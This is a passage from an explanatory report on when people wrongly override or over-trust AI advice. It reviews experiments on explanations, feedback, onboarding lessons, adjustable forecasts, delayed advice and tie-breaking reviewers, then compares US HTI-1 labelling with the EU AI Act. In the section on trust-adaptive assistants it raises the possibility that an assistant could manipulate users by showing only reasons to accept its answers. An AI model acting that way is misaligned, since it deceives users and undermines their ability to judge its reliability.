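In the same experiment, 257 students at a Chinese teaching hospital each answered 15 prescribing questions, with five possible medicines per question. They spread 100 points across the medicines according to how likely each was to be correct, saw advice from GPT-4o, and spread the points again. Their pay depended on giving honest probabilities. In a separate test beforehand, they answered 61.7% of similar questions correctly on their own.

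The researchers randomly assigned students to see either a single recommendation or the AI's top two choices with a probability for each. A random half of each group also saw the AI's reasons.

| GPT-4o's advice | Change in accuracy from adding an explanation |
|---|---|
| Right | +6.3 points |
| Wrong | −4.9 points |
| Wrong, shown as a single recommendation | −3.1 points |
| Wrong, shown with probabilities | −6.6 points |

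Explanations therefore made students more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. They changed students' minds nearly three times as much when the advice was wrong, so students became worse at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

Khanna and colleagues call this a paradox of transparency, but the explanations raised average accuracy by 3.3 points because GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would improve average accuracy with any AI that was right more than 44% of the time. The researchers expect more capable models to make the problem worse, because they will write more persuasive reasons for their wrong answers. That is possible, but more capable models will also give fewer wrong answers. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, explanations would have to lower people's accuracy by about 57 points when the AI is wrong to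 cancel out a 6.3-point gain when it is right.

One group did much worse with explanations than the average suggests. Students who knew a lot and were suitably unsure of themselves gained only 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. Explanations help these students overall only if the AI is right more than about 78% of the time, and GPT-4o did not reach that level. The biggest gains went to students who knew little and were sure of themselves, who had the least reason to keep their own answers.

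Showing probabilities made the explanations more harmful, which is surprising because a 70% score should be a warning. The researchers suggest that a persuasive explanation removes the doubt that the number leaves. For a question about a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack, the AI gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being right and fenofibrate 30%. It discussed the benefits of both, then said that statins should come first for patients like him. A student who had taken the 30% seriously might well have stopped worrying about it after reading the explanation.

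Showing explanations only when the advice was right would have raised the overall gain from 3.3 points to about 4.6. No system can do that perfectly, so Khanna and colleagues propose a rough substitute: showing explanations only when the AI is highly confident. This depends on how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, and an overconfident model would attach explanations to many of its mistakes.

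A smaller trial was less favourable to explanations. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to different kinds of explanation or to none. Misleading explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. With so few students, the trial could have missed a gain as large as the one Khanna and colleagues found.

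A faulty explanation can also lead people to override a correct answer. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) studied this with chest X-rays, varying whether the AI's advice was correct and how accurate its explanation was. People did worse when correct advice came with an explanation full of errors. Someone who spots a false statement about an X-ray has reason to doubt the conclusion. Accurate explanations also did harm when the advice was wrong, because they led people to agree with it.

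### Experts and beginners

People who know the subject should be better at checking an explanation. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (Xu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) tested this with skin conditions. Lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, while primary care clinicians had the harder task of listing the conditions an image might show. Both groups worked with and without an AI. The AI gave either its prediction and confidence alone, or those plus similar images, a heat map of the important areas, or an explanation written by a language model.

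Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that all the explanation methods made lay people more accurate, mostly because they deferred to an AI that was usually right. They deferred most to the written explanations, found vague ones more convincing, and were more confident in their wrong answers after reading them. Wrong explanations did not mislead clinicians, who did best when shown only the AI's prediction. Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and can check the explanation against it, whereas lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

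The two groups had different tasks, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. The study also found that the people who did worst without help deferred most. The researchers treat this as a danger, which it is when the AI errs, but someone who can barely tell a harmless mole from a cancerous one has good reason to defer to a system that can.

Explanations don't always make people defer more. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician to estimate foetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages. The participants worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier scans that resembled the new one, much as a sonographer might compare a foetus with others she has seen at 30 weeks.

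| | Average error | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days | 35% |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days | 70% |
| With the estimate and an explanation | 14.3 days | 73% |
| Model alone | 9.4 days | |

The model's estimate helped clinicians a great deal. They improved further with explanations, but that could be due to chance or practice, since everyone saw the explanations last. Clinicians would have done better still by copying the model. The explanations did not solve under-reliance, since clinicians who saw them still ignored the model when it was closer to the truth about twice as often as they followed it when it was further away.

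The explanations also affected people in opposite ways. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who said they found the explanations helpful tended to improve, and some of the others got worse. The researchers could not predict who would improve from anything they knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their experience. Trust ratings fell slightly on average, though not significantly, and Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some people lost trust because the model's reasons didn't match their own way of estimating age. These findings are tentative because the study had only ten participants.

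A larger study of specialists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had a better result. Its 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also had explanations. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The explanations resembled a dermatologist's own, which may have made them easier to check. If so, how easily experts could check the explanations could account for both the sonographers' mixed results and the dermatologists' gains, but only a study that gave the same experts both kinds of explanation could confirm this.

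*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that nearly every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give an AI's advice, but does not necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. Most of this evidence fits that conclusion. The paper cautiously extends the concern to the step-by-step reasoning that many language models now display. Extra reliance can still help when the AI is more accurate than its user, as with the explanations that Dzindolet and colleagues gave their students.

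### Checking an answer claim by claim

A system can break an answer into separate factual claims and link each one to a source, instead of giving reasons for the answer as a whole. A doctor who doubts part of a treatment recommendation can then look up the guideline behind that part. People could also check the advice themselves on the logic questions in Bo and colleagues' study, where a reminder to do so seemed to help.

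*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of their trust in a language model's cancer treatment recommendations. Claim-by-claim checking raised the share expressing trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. More traditional ways of making the recommendations transparent also raised trust, but by roughly a quarter to a half as much, measured in standard deviations.

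That is a very large increase, but it doesn't show that the clinicians would make better decisions. If 90 of 100 recommendations are right, the same rise in trust could come from trusting the 90 right ones more, the 10 wrong ones more, or both.

| | Right recommendations trusted | Wrong recommendations trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 24 of 90 | 3 of 10 |
| After, if checking raises trust in all recommendations equally | 60 of 90 | 7 of 10 |
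| After, if clinicians trust only right recommendations | 67 of 90 | 0 of 10 |

Clinicians trust about 67 recommendations in both of the "after" rows. In one, they trust 36 more right recommendations and four more wrong ones, which is probably a good trade unless the wrong ones are dangerous. In the other, they have learned to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If most recommendations are right, the extra trust should reduce spurious overrides in both cases, provided that clinicians act on it.

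Links to sources help only if clinicians use them. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) notes that busy professionals may not have time to check an answer against the documents it cites, and that a citation alone may leave them searching a long document for the relevant passage. The paper therefore examines answers that include word-for-word quotations. It checks whether each claim has a citation, whether the quotation appears in the source, and whether the quotation fully supports the claim. Software can do the first two checks reliably. The third requires judgement, so the paper uses other language models for it, after comparing their assessments with people's.

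Some errors would pass all three checks. A drug recommendation can include only correct quotes from the guideline and still be wrong because it doesn't account for the patient's kidney disease. The same combination of accurate explanations and wrong advice misled people in the chest X-ray study, where the explanations made the advice more convincing. A clinician who has just confirmed five claims may feel surer of the recommendation than one who has checked nothing, and be less likely to ask what it left out.

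A trial could test for this by planting false claims and omissions in some recommendations and recording which ones clinicians accept. If claim-by-claim checking works as intended, they should reject fewer correct recommendations and more that contain false claims. How often they accept recommendations with omissions would show whether they had also stopped looking for problems that a list of sources can't reveal.

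## What do training, feedback and control add?

Descriptions, confidence scores and explanations give people information about an AI. People can also learn from experience when to rely on it. Changing who judges first, or who has the final say, can prevent overrides of correct output even if people don't learn when to rely on the AI.

### Learning from the right answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people respond to an AI's track record. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth,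 it always disagreed with the participant.

Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation and others did not. The table gives the share who switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and fifth question | Told the right answers? | Model right four times | Model right twice | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
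| 2, participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3, participant sure and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, people followed a model that had been wrong four times about as readily as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. In Experiment 2, participants rated the always-right model as making fewer mistakes than the others, but they didn't act on this difference.

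Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. The first two experiments fit that conclusion, but in the third, 67% of people who had seen confirmation of the model's perfect record followed it, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. With about 50 people in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback can apparently also build reliance on a good model when people are sure of their own answers, which is when they are most likely to override it.

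The model's fifth answer in Experiment 3 was always wrong, so this extra reliance led people to give fewer correct answers. Relying on the model was still reasonable, because its record until then had been perfect, including on questions people had been sure about. They learned from feedback how often the model was right, but not how to tell when it was wrong.

Spurious overrides were fairly rare in these conversations. When participants without feedback were sure of a wrong answer and the model argued for the right one, they rejected the right answer 17% of the time in Experiment 2 and 19% in Experiment 3. An answer that a model argues for in conversation, even for a minute or so, may be harder to reject than the bare recommendations in many other studies. In Experiment 3, people who saw only a one-line hint switched answers far less often. Participants also earned nothing for correct answers,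 so they had little reason to resist.

### Why overridden answers go unchecked

Few jobs offer feedback this prompt and clear. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask language models about things they don't already know, which makes errors hard for them to spot. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A failed job application may have nothing to do with the AI's help, and some questions about history or relationships never get a settled answer.

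Overriding the AI can make the problem worse, because people usually see only the results of what they did. Suppose an AI recommends approving 100 loans, and 90 of the borrowers would repay. A loan officer rejects 30 at random and approves the other 70. She sees 63 borrowers repay and seven default, but she never learns that 27 of the 30 people she turned away would have repaid. If she assumes that all 30 would have defaulted, she will conclude that the AI was right about only 63 of the 100, and she will have no records that show her mistake.

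An employer could check some of its staff's overrides. A lender could approve a small random share of the loans its staff want to refuse, to see whether they are repaid, and accept a few extra defaults. A hospital could send a random sample of overridden scans to another radiologist. The sample has to be random because the overrides that come to light through complaints or accidents are not typical.

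Even complete feedback doesn't correct every cause of spurious overrides. The fact-checkers who worked with GPT-4o saw the right answer after every statement and still gave their own evidence too much weight.

### Teaching with selected examples

Training on cases with known answers can give people feedback before the work starts. A trainer can also choose cases that show where the AI is strong and weak, so people don't have to wait for those cases to turn up.

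Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, designed an algorithm to choose them. It assumes that people judge a new case by remembering similar ones. It therefore picks the examples that would improve decisions most if people applied each lesson to the cases around it. Each lesson has four steps:

1. The person answers a question or hands it to the AI.
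2. The person learns the right answer, the AI's answer, and whether handing over would have been wise.
3. The person sees two more examples, one where the same lesson applies and one just outside its limits.
4. The person writes a rule, such as "the AI is good at questions about music".

The researchers tested this with online workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. They simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty people took nine lessons and then answered 15 test questions. The AI was right on seven of these. Participants could hand a question over to the AI but could not see its answer first. Another 50 people had no lessons but had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers.

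Both groups scored about 58 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones. The taught group scored higher than the other group on questions they answered themselves (68 against 58) and lower on those they handed to the AI (51 against 58). They had learned when to answer for themselves, but they were barely better than chance at choosing when to use the AI.

The half of the taught group who wrote accurate rules scored nine points higher than the other half, though people who can work out the rule may also be better at answering the questions.

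Since so many people missed the lesson, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had a language model write the rules instead. Their system first records how people do the task with and without the AI, and looks for groups of similar cases where people rely on it too much or too little. The language model then describes each group in words. The system looks for cases outside the group that match the description and cases inside it that match badly, then prompts the model to revise the description.

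The onboarding began with a few practice cases and a "human-AI card", which resembles a model card but also reports how accurate people are. Then, for each rule, participants judged an example with the AI's help, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read the rule with more examples. At the end, they repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

The researchers tried this on two tasks. In one, participants spotted traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, with about 50 people in each main group. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5. Everyone read the card, and some participants also saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI beside each case that matched a rule.

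| | Traffic lights, accuracy | Multiple choice, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, card only | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Card and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Card and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Card, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic-light task, the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 points over the card alone. The card listed the AI's accuracy on different types of image, but some of its categories were hard to use. The AI's listed accuracy was 62% on images with one to four traffic lights and 86% on images with none. Someone who can't tell whether a blurred photograph contains a traffic light doesn't know which figure applies.

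It is less clear that the rules made the difference. Another group, which practised on examples chosen by a different method and got feedback but no rules, reached 80.4%. That was not significantly better than the card alone, but its gap of about two points from the group with rules could also be chance.

The lessons had no detectable effect on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that there was less to teach because the AI far outperformed people, and that GPT-3.5's explanations often indicated uncertainty. Both studies used online workers, so they don't show how much doctors would learn from such lessons. The lessons would also need updating whenever a new model made different mistakes.

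### Letting people adjust the forecast

People may accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can change its answers a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with the kind of forecasting task they had used to study aversion. In Study 1, 288 people forecast how 20 students had ranked on a mathematics test, as percentiles. They learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and most had to choose between the model and their own judgement before starting. The researchers varied what people could do if they chose the model:

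- With no changes allowed, 32% chose it.
- With adjustments of up to 10 percentiles allowed on every forecast, 76% chose it.
- With unlimited changes allowed on 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% chose it.

A fourth group saw every forecast from the model and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

Once people had some control, the amount hardly mattered. In Study 3, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, 68% when they could adjust them by up to two percentiles, and 71% when the limit was either five or ten. On average, people who chose the model adjusted its forecasts by less than they were allowed, moving them five percentiles when the limit was ten and 1.33 when it was two.

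These adjustments can make forecasts worse, but moving a forecast by two percentiles can't add more than two percentiles to its error. In Study 3, adjustments within the two-percentile limit therefore added at most 1.33 percentiles to the average error of the model's users.

Suppose people's own forecasts are off by *d* percentiles more than the model's, whether or not they can adjust the model's. The two-percentile option gets another 21% of people to use the model, which reduces the average error by 0.21*d*. The adjustments add at most 0.68 × 1.33, or about 0.9. So even in the worst case, offering the option reduces the average error if *d* is more than about 4.3. With the ten-percentile limit, *d* would have to be more than about 15, though almost the same share of people use the model.

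The adjustments probably did less harm than that, since some must have moved forecasts in the right direction. In Studies 1 and 3, every group that could adjust the model made smaller errors on average than the group that could not. Looser limits can remove this advantage. In Study 2, which used the airline passenger task, 77% of people chose the model when they could change 10 of its forecasts by any amount, but they made such large changes that the group did no better than people who could not change anything.

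In Study 4, the benefit lasted after people had seen the model's errors. People who could adjust its forecasts were more satisfied, kept more confidence in it and were more willing to use it again. Limited adjustments led to better long-term results than unlimited ones.

A tight limit on adjustments blocks useful private information. If the baker from the earlier example could change the forecast of 100 loaves by only 10, she would still be 70 short on the day of the festival. She would need a way to report the festival and exceed the limit. Small adjustments are also impossible in yes/no decisions, such as whether to diagnose a fracture.

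### Showing the advice later

For yes/no decisions, designers can instead change when people see the AI's answer. People who see it before deciding may accept it without thinking, but those who decide first may then defend their own answer.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people saw its answer either from the start or only if they asked for it. When they had to ask, they did so in 26.5% of cases and tended to follow the advice. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. But when the AI was right, people did slightly worse if they had to ask, because they often didn't ask when they needed help.

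Another experiment, with 86 people, compared showing the AI's answer from the start with showing it only when it contradicted the person's own answer. The paper concludes that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but leads people to reject correct advice more often. Whether this experiment supports that conclusion depends on the denominator used to calculate the rates. The table converts the experiment's percentages into results per 1,000 pairs of photographs.

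| | Advice from the start | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answers rejected | 56 | 40 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted after the person saw them | 21 | 9 |
| Wrong AI answers that matched the person's own, so the person never saw them | None | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 923 | 932 |

Over all cases, people who saw advice only after a disagreement made fewer spurious overrides than people who saw all of it, 40 instead of 56. But more of their final answers repeated the AI's mistakes, 28 instead of 21, because nothing prompted them to reconsider when they had made the same mistake themselves. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. People who saw the delayed advice rejected 41% of the correct advice they saw, compared with 6% for people who saw all of it, but the 6% includes hundreds of easy cases in which almost anyone would have agreed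 with the AI.

### Giving disagreements to a second person

Someone who has just given an answer may not be the best judge of whether the AI's answer is better. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose giving that decision to someone else. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, judges the case to break the tie.

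The researchers tested the idea on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions about subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and the risk of rearrest. They paired people who had judged the same case without AI and worked out what each pair and the AI would have decided together. These joint decisions were on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than the decisions of one person who was shown the AI's advice.

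When people disagreed with an AI adviser that was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas a second person who judged the case independently agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people rejected its advice 80% of the time, while the second person sided against it only 47% of the time. Letting the second person settle disagreements was still more accurate overall, because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

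The table applies these rates to the 340 disagreements in the thousand-case example, where the AI is right 90% of the time.

| Who settles the disagreement | Correct AI answers rejected | Wrong AI answers rejected | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 178 | 56 | 778 |
| A second person, judging independently | 78 | 33 | 855 |
| The AI | 0 | 0 | 900 |

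The second person prevents 100 spurious overrides but also prevents 23 warranted ones. Following the AI every time would still do better, because the AI is right in 79% of the disagreements. If everyone's errors are independent, the tree beats the AI alone only when the second person is right more than 79% of the time. This supports Berger and colleagues' suggestion to reserve tie-breaks for the most skilled staff.

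Weak tie-breakers can ruin the procedure. The tree did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three were from a study of fake hotel reviews in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

The tree needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so it takes more labour than giving one person advice. Letting the AI decide the cases on which it is confident would save labour, but some organisations need a person to approve every decision. The tree also accepts any mistake that the first person and the AI share, which happens in 30 of the 1,000 cases in the example. Because the researchers built their results from old decisions, nobody in the data knew they were breaking a tie. A junior doctor who knows that the first opinion came from a senior colleague may be less independent.

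### Assistants that respond to distrust

All of these procedures treat every user the same way, although some people trust an AI too little and others too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) studied assistants that change their behaviour as a user's trust changes. Members of the public answered 30 school science questions each, and doctors diagnosed 30 invented patients each. For each question, participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer and confidence score, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

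Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they then accepted its diagnoses. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower.

When a person's trust rating was below 5, the assistant added reasons in favour of its answer, and when it was above 8, the assistant gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. Both changes reduced the mistakes they targeted and generally worked better than showing the same kind of explanation every time. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before answering also reduced over-reliance. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

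Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, but one used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group. When trust was low, supporting reasons cut people's rejection of correct answers from 65% to 44%. When trust was high, opposing reasons cut their acceptance of wrong answers from 56% to 42%.

An AI assistant used at work would have to find out how much its user trusts it. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of earlier answers, and the best had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings. The assistant could keep asking its user, but busy people may stop answering carefully. Participants learned the right answer after every question, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work without feedback.

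High trust is sometimes justified, too. The simulated AI in the diagnosis task was right about 71% of the time and doctors working alone about 74%, so doctors had good reason to be cautious. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a trust rating of 9 out of 10 may be reasonable, and listing reasons to doubt its answers could lead people to override correct ones. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual reliability. They also warn that a system that tracks trust could manipulate its users. A company that profits when people use its assistant could keep the reasons for accepting its answers and drop the reasons for doubting them.

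## What must users be told by law?

Developers have little commercial reason to publicise their products' weaknesses, so some governments require them to. The United States has required this for certain health software since January 2025, but the requirement will end on 28 December 2026. The European Union has passed a much broader law, whose duties for high-risk AI begin in December 2027. Both laws are meant mainly to help people catch an AI's mistakes, and neither directly addresses why people reject correct answers.

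### The American label

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that American hospitals use for patient records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of them had it in 2021. In January 2024, ONC published a rule, HTI-1, that required certified software to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool it supplied, such as a sepsis alert. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the rule's repeal, the attributes covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how well it performed, and how the developer would monitor it.

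Some of this could help a doctor decide when to override. The California Department of Justice (2026), in a letter opposing the repeal, describes an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used health spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower spending because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A doctor who knows the score is based on spending has good reason to override a low score for a very ill patient who has rarely been able to get treatment, but that reason doesn't apply to a patient who sees specialists regularly.

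However, the software didn't have to show this information next to the score. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers had to provide a plain-language description "via direct display, drill down, or link out", so a link was enough. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!", which suggests that ONC didn't expect every clinician to come across them in their work.

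### Why ONC dropped it

ONC finalised the HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. ONC had originally proposed removing 34, but it kept its plan to end both the source attribute requirement and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

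ONC made its case in the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025). Software developers had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC added that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute, or that the requirement had led anyone to remove a faulty algorithm or test one on local patients.

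This is weak evidence that nobody read the labels. ONC reported a lack of public data less than a year after the requirement began, and its main source on clinicians' behaviour was a letter from a trade association of the companies that had to comply. ONC may have been able to get better data. To justify removing a different requirement, the same proposal cites usage figures from three large developers, including 66 million medications that Epic's customers had reconciled between patient records. It gives no comparable count of how often users opened source attributes or how often they could have.

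Still, ONC's conclusion about clinicians is plausible. Clinicians are unlikely to follow a link to read about training data while treating a patient, and those Mingels interviewed wanted a short summary inside the software they already used. These could be reasons to shorten the label and move it closer to the prediction, but they are also reasons to doubt that the existing label changed many overrides.

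When ONC introduced HTI-1, it estimated that greater transparency would save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would choose and use more accurate models. By late 2025, it had found no research showing that the labels had improved hospitals' evaluation or use of AI. ONC now expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that estimate covers the entire rule, so it doesn't show what the labels cost.

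The proposal also gave reasons unrelated to whether anyone read the labels, citing an executive order on removing barriers to AI development and developers' complaints that other companies selling similar AI didn't face the same oversight. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The post objects that many decision-support tools don't go through the FDA's medical device review.

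### The readers in the back office

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the labels. Some argued that the labels' main readers were the hospital staff who buy software, govern its use and check its safety, rather than clinicians. A committee could ask for the label before a tool went live, and later compare the developer's promises with the tool's results.

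If so, counting how often people open a label is a poor test of its value. One committee member who reads it once and rejects a bad sepsis model could help thousands of patients. But ONC had considered administrators as well as clinicians, and said it had no evidence that either group used the information. To answer that, the objectors needed to show that labels had changed which models hospitals bought or how hospitals used them.

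California's letter mostly shows that hospitals want more information. The state's attorney general began questioning hospitals about their algorithms in 2022. Many said they relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and knew little about how it worked. The letter also cites a 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency important. The coalition has introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. This is good evidence of demand, but people can consider a document important without reading it.

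The letter's legal argument is stronger. Federal law requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs. Without the labels, hospitals have to get this information from developers some other way. California also argued that if clinicians found the labels hard to use, ONC should improve them.

But better purchasing might not reduce spurious overrides. Suppose a committee uses the labels to replace the AI in the thousand-case example, which is right 90% of the time, with one that is right 95% of the time. A person who always follows the AI makes 50 more correct decisions. A person who hasn't been told when to rely on the AI, and settles disagreements by coin toss, makes only 25 more. Her spurious overrides rise from 135 to about 143, because the new AI gives more correct answers for her to reject.

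Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, though small hospitals may have less power to insist. The post also advises hospitals to record which alerts their staff override. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and the figure rose to 84% after human review, so reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

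That looks like a very high override rate, but the AI may have passed some of those requests to a person without recommending a denial. The figures also don't show which approvals were right. To learn that, Medicare would need a second, independent review of a sample of cases. A label written before the pilot could not have provided this information, because it depends on how the AI and its reviewers work together.

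### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act covers far more than health. Its rules for high-risk systems apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 13 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to supply instructions for use. These must state:

- the system's intended purpose and its expected accuracy, including how the provider measured it;
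- known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy or create risks;
- where appropriate, its performance for the particular groups of people it is meant for;
- where applicable, information to help the organisation using it interpret the output.

Under these rules, the developer of the fracture tool described earlier could not publish only an overall accuracy of 92.5% if it knew that the tool was much worse on children. But the Act doesn't explicitly require developers to report how often a "no fracture" result is wrong, or how often the tool is right when a doctor disagrees with it, which are the figures that would help a doctor most.

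Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and decide in any situation to disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

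Article 14 has no matching warning about rejecting correct output. The duty to help overseers understand a system's capacities could cover it indirectly, since someone who knows where a system is strong has less reason to override it there. Article 14 also aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a needless override can harm all three. But a company that trains its staff from the list in Article 14 is explicitly told only to warn them about trusting the AI too much. Like a general disclaimer, that warning could make people more suspicious of both right and wrong answers.

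A one-sided warning makes sense when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by face, Article 14 forbids acting on a match unless at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Suppose each reviewer rejects 10% of correct matches and accepts 30% of false ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to agree cuts the share of false matches accepted from 30% to 9%, but raises the share of correct matches rejected from 10% to 19%. That may be worthwhile if a false match could get an innocent person arrested.

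Warning overseers only about accepting wrong outputs is harder to justify for a loan or a scan, where rejecting a correct output can mean that someone loses a house or waits longer for tumour treatment. The two errors may be about equally harmful in these cases, so an overseer needs to know about both.

These duties are not yet in force. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

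| | HTI-1, United States | AI Act, European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who must provide the information | Developers of certified health software | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Who it is for | Users of the software | Organisations using the system, and the people they choose to oversee it |
| Must those organisations train anyone? | No | They must choose overseers with the necessary training |
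| Explicit warning about over-reliance | No | Yes |
| Explicit warning about under-reliance | No | No |
| Status | Ends 28 December 2026 | Begins 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Neither law would much help the accountant who asked GPT-6 Astra about a tax deduction. HTI-1 covered only health software, and ordinary tax advice is not among the AI Act's high-risk uses. The Act has separate documentation rules for general-purpose models, but that documentation is for regulators and companies that build products on the models.

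### Is the power to override enough?

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems are too optimistic. Adding a person to the process doesn't by itself make decisions better. An overseer who lacks the time, information or authority to challenge the system may approve whatever it produces, and the organisation may then blame that person for the system's errors.

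These are mostly reasons to expect too few overrides. The American bail judges show that even overseers with real power can override too often. Their authority, training and pretrial reports met much of what Article 14 requires, yet most of them did worse than the algorithm. An inspector who checked only whether the judges understood the system and could reject its advice would have found little wrong.

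The two laws rest on different ideas about who reads documentation. With HTI-1, ONC expected the same 31 facts to help hospitals choose tools and clinicians use them, but didn't require either group to read those facts. The AI Act is more realistic in one respect, because it makes the organisation responsible for finding capable overseers instead of relying on a busy nurse to look up the instructions. But correct instructions are still far from enough to ensure a correct decision about one patient or loan applicant.

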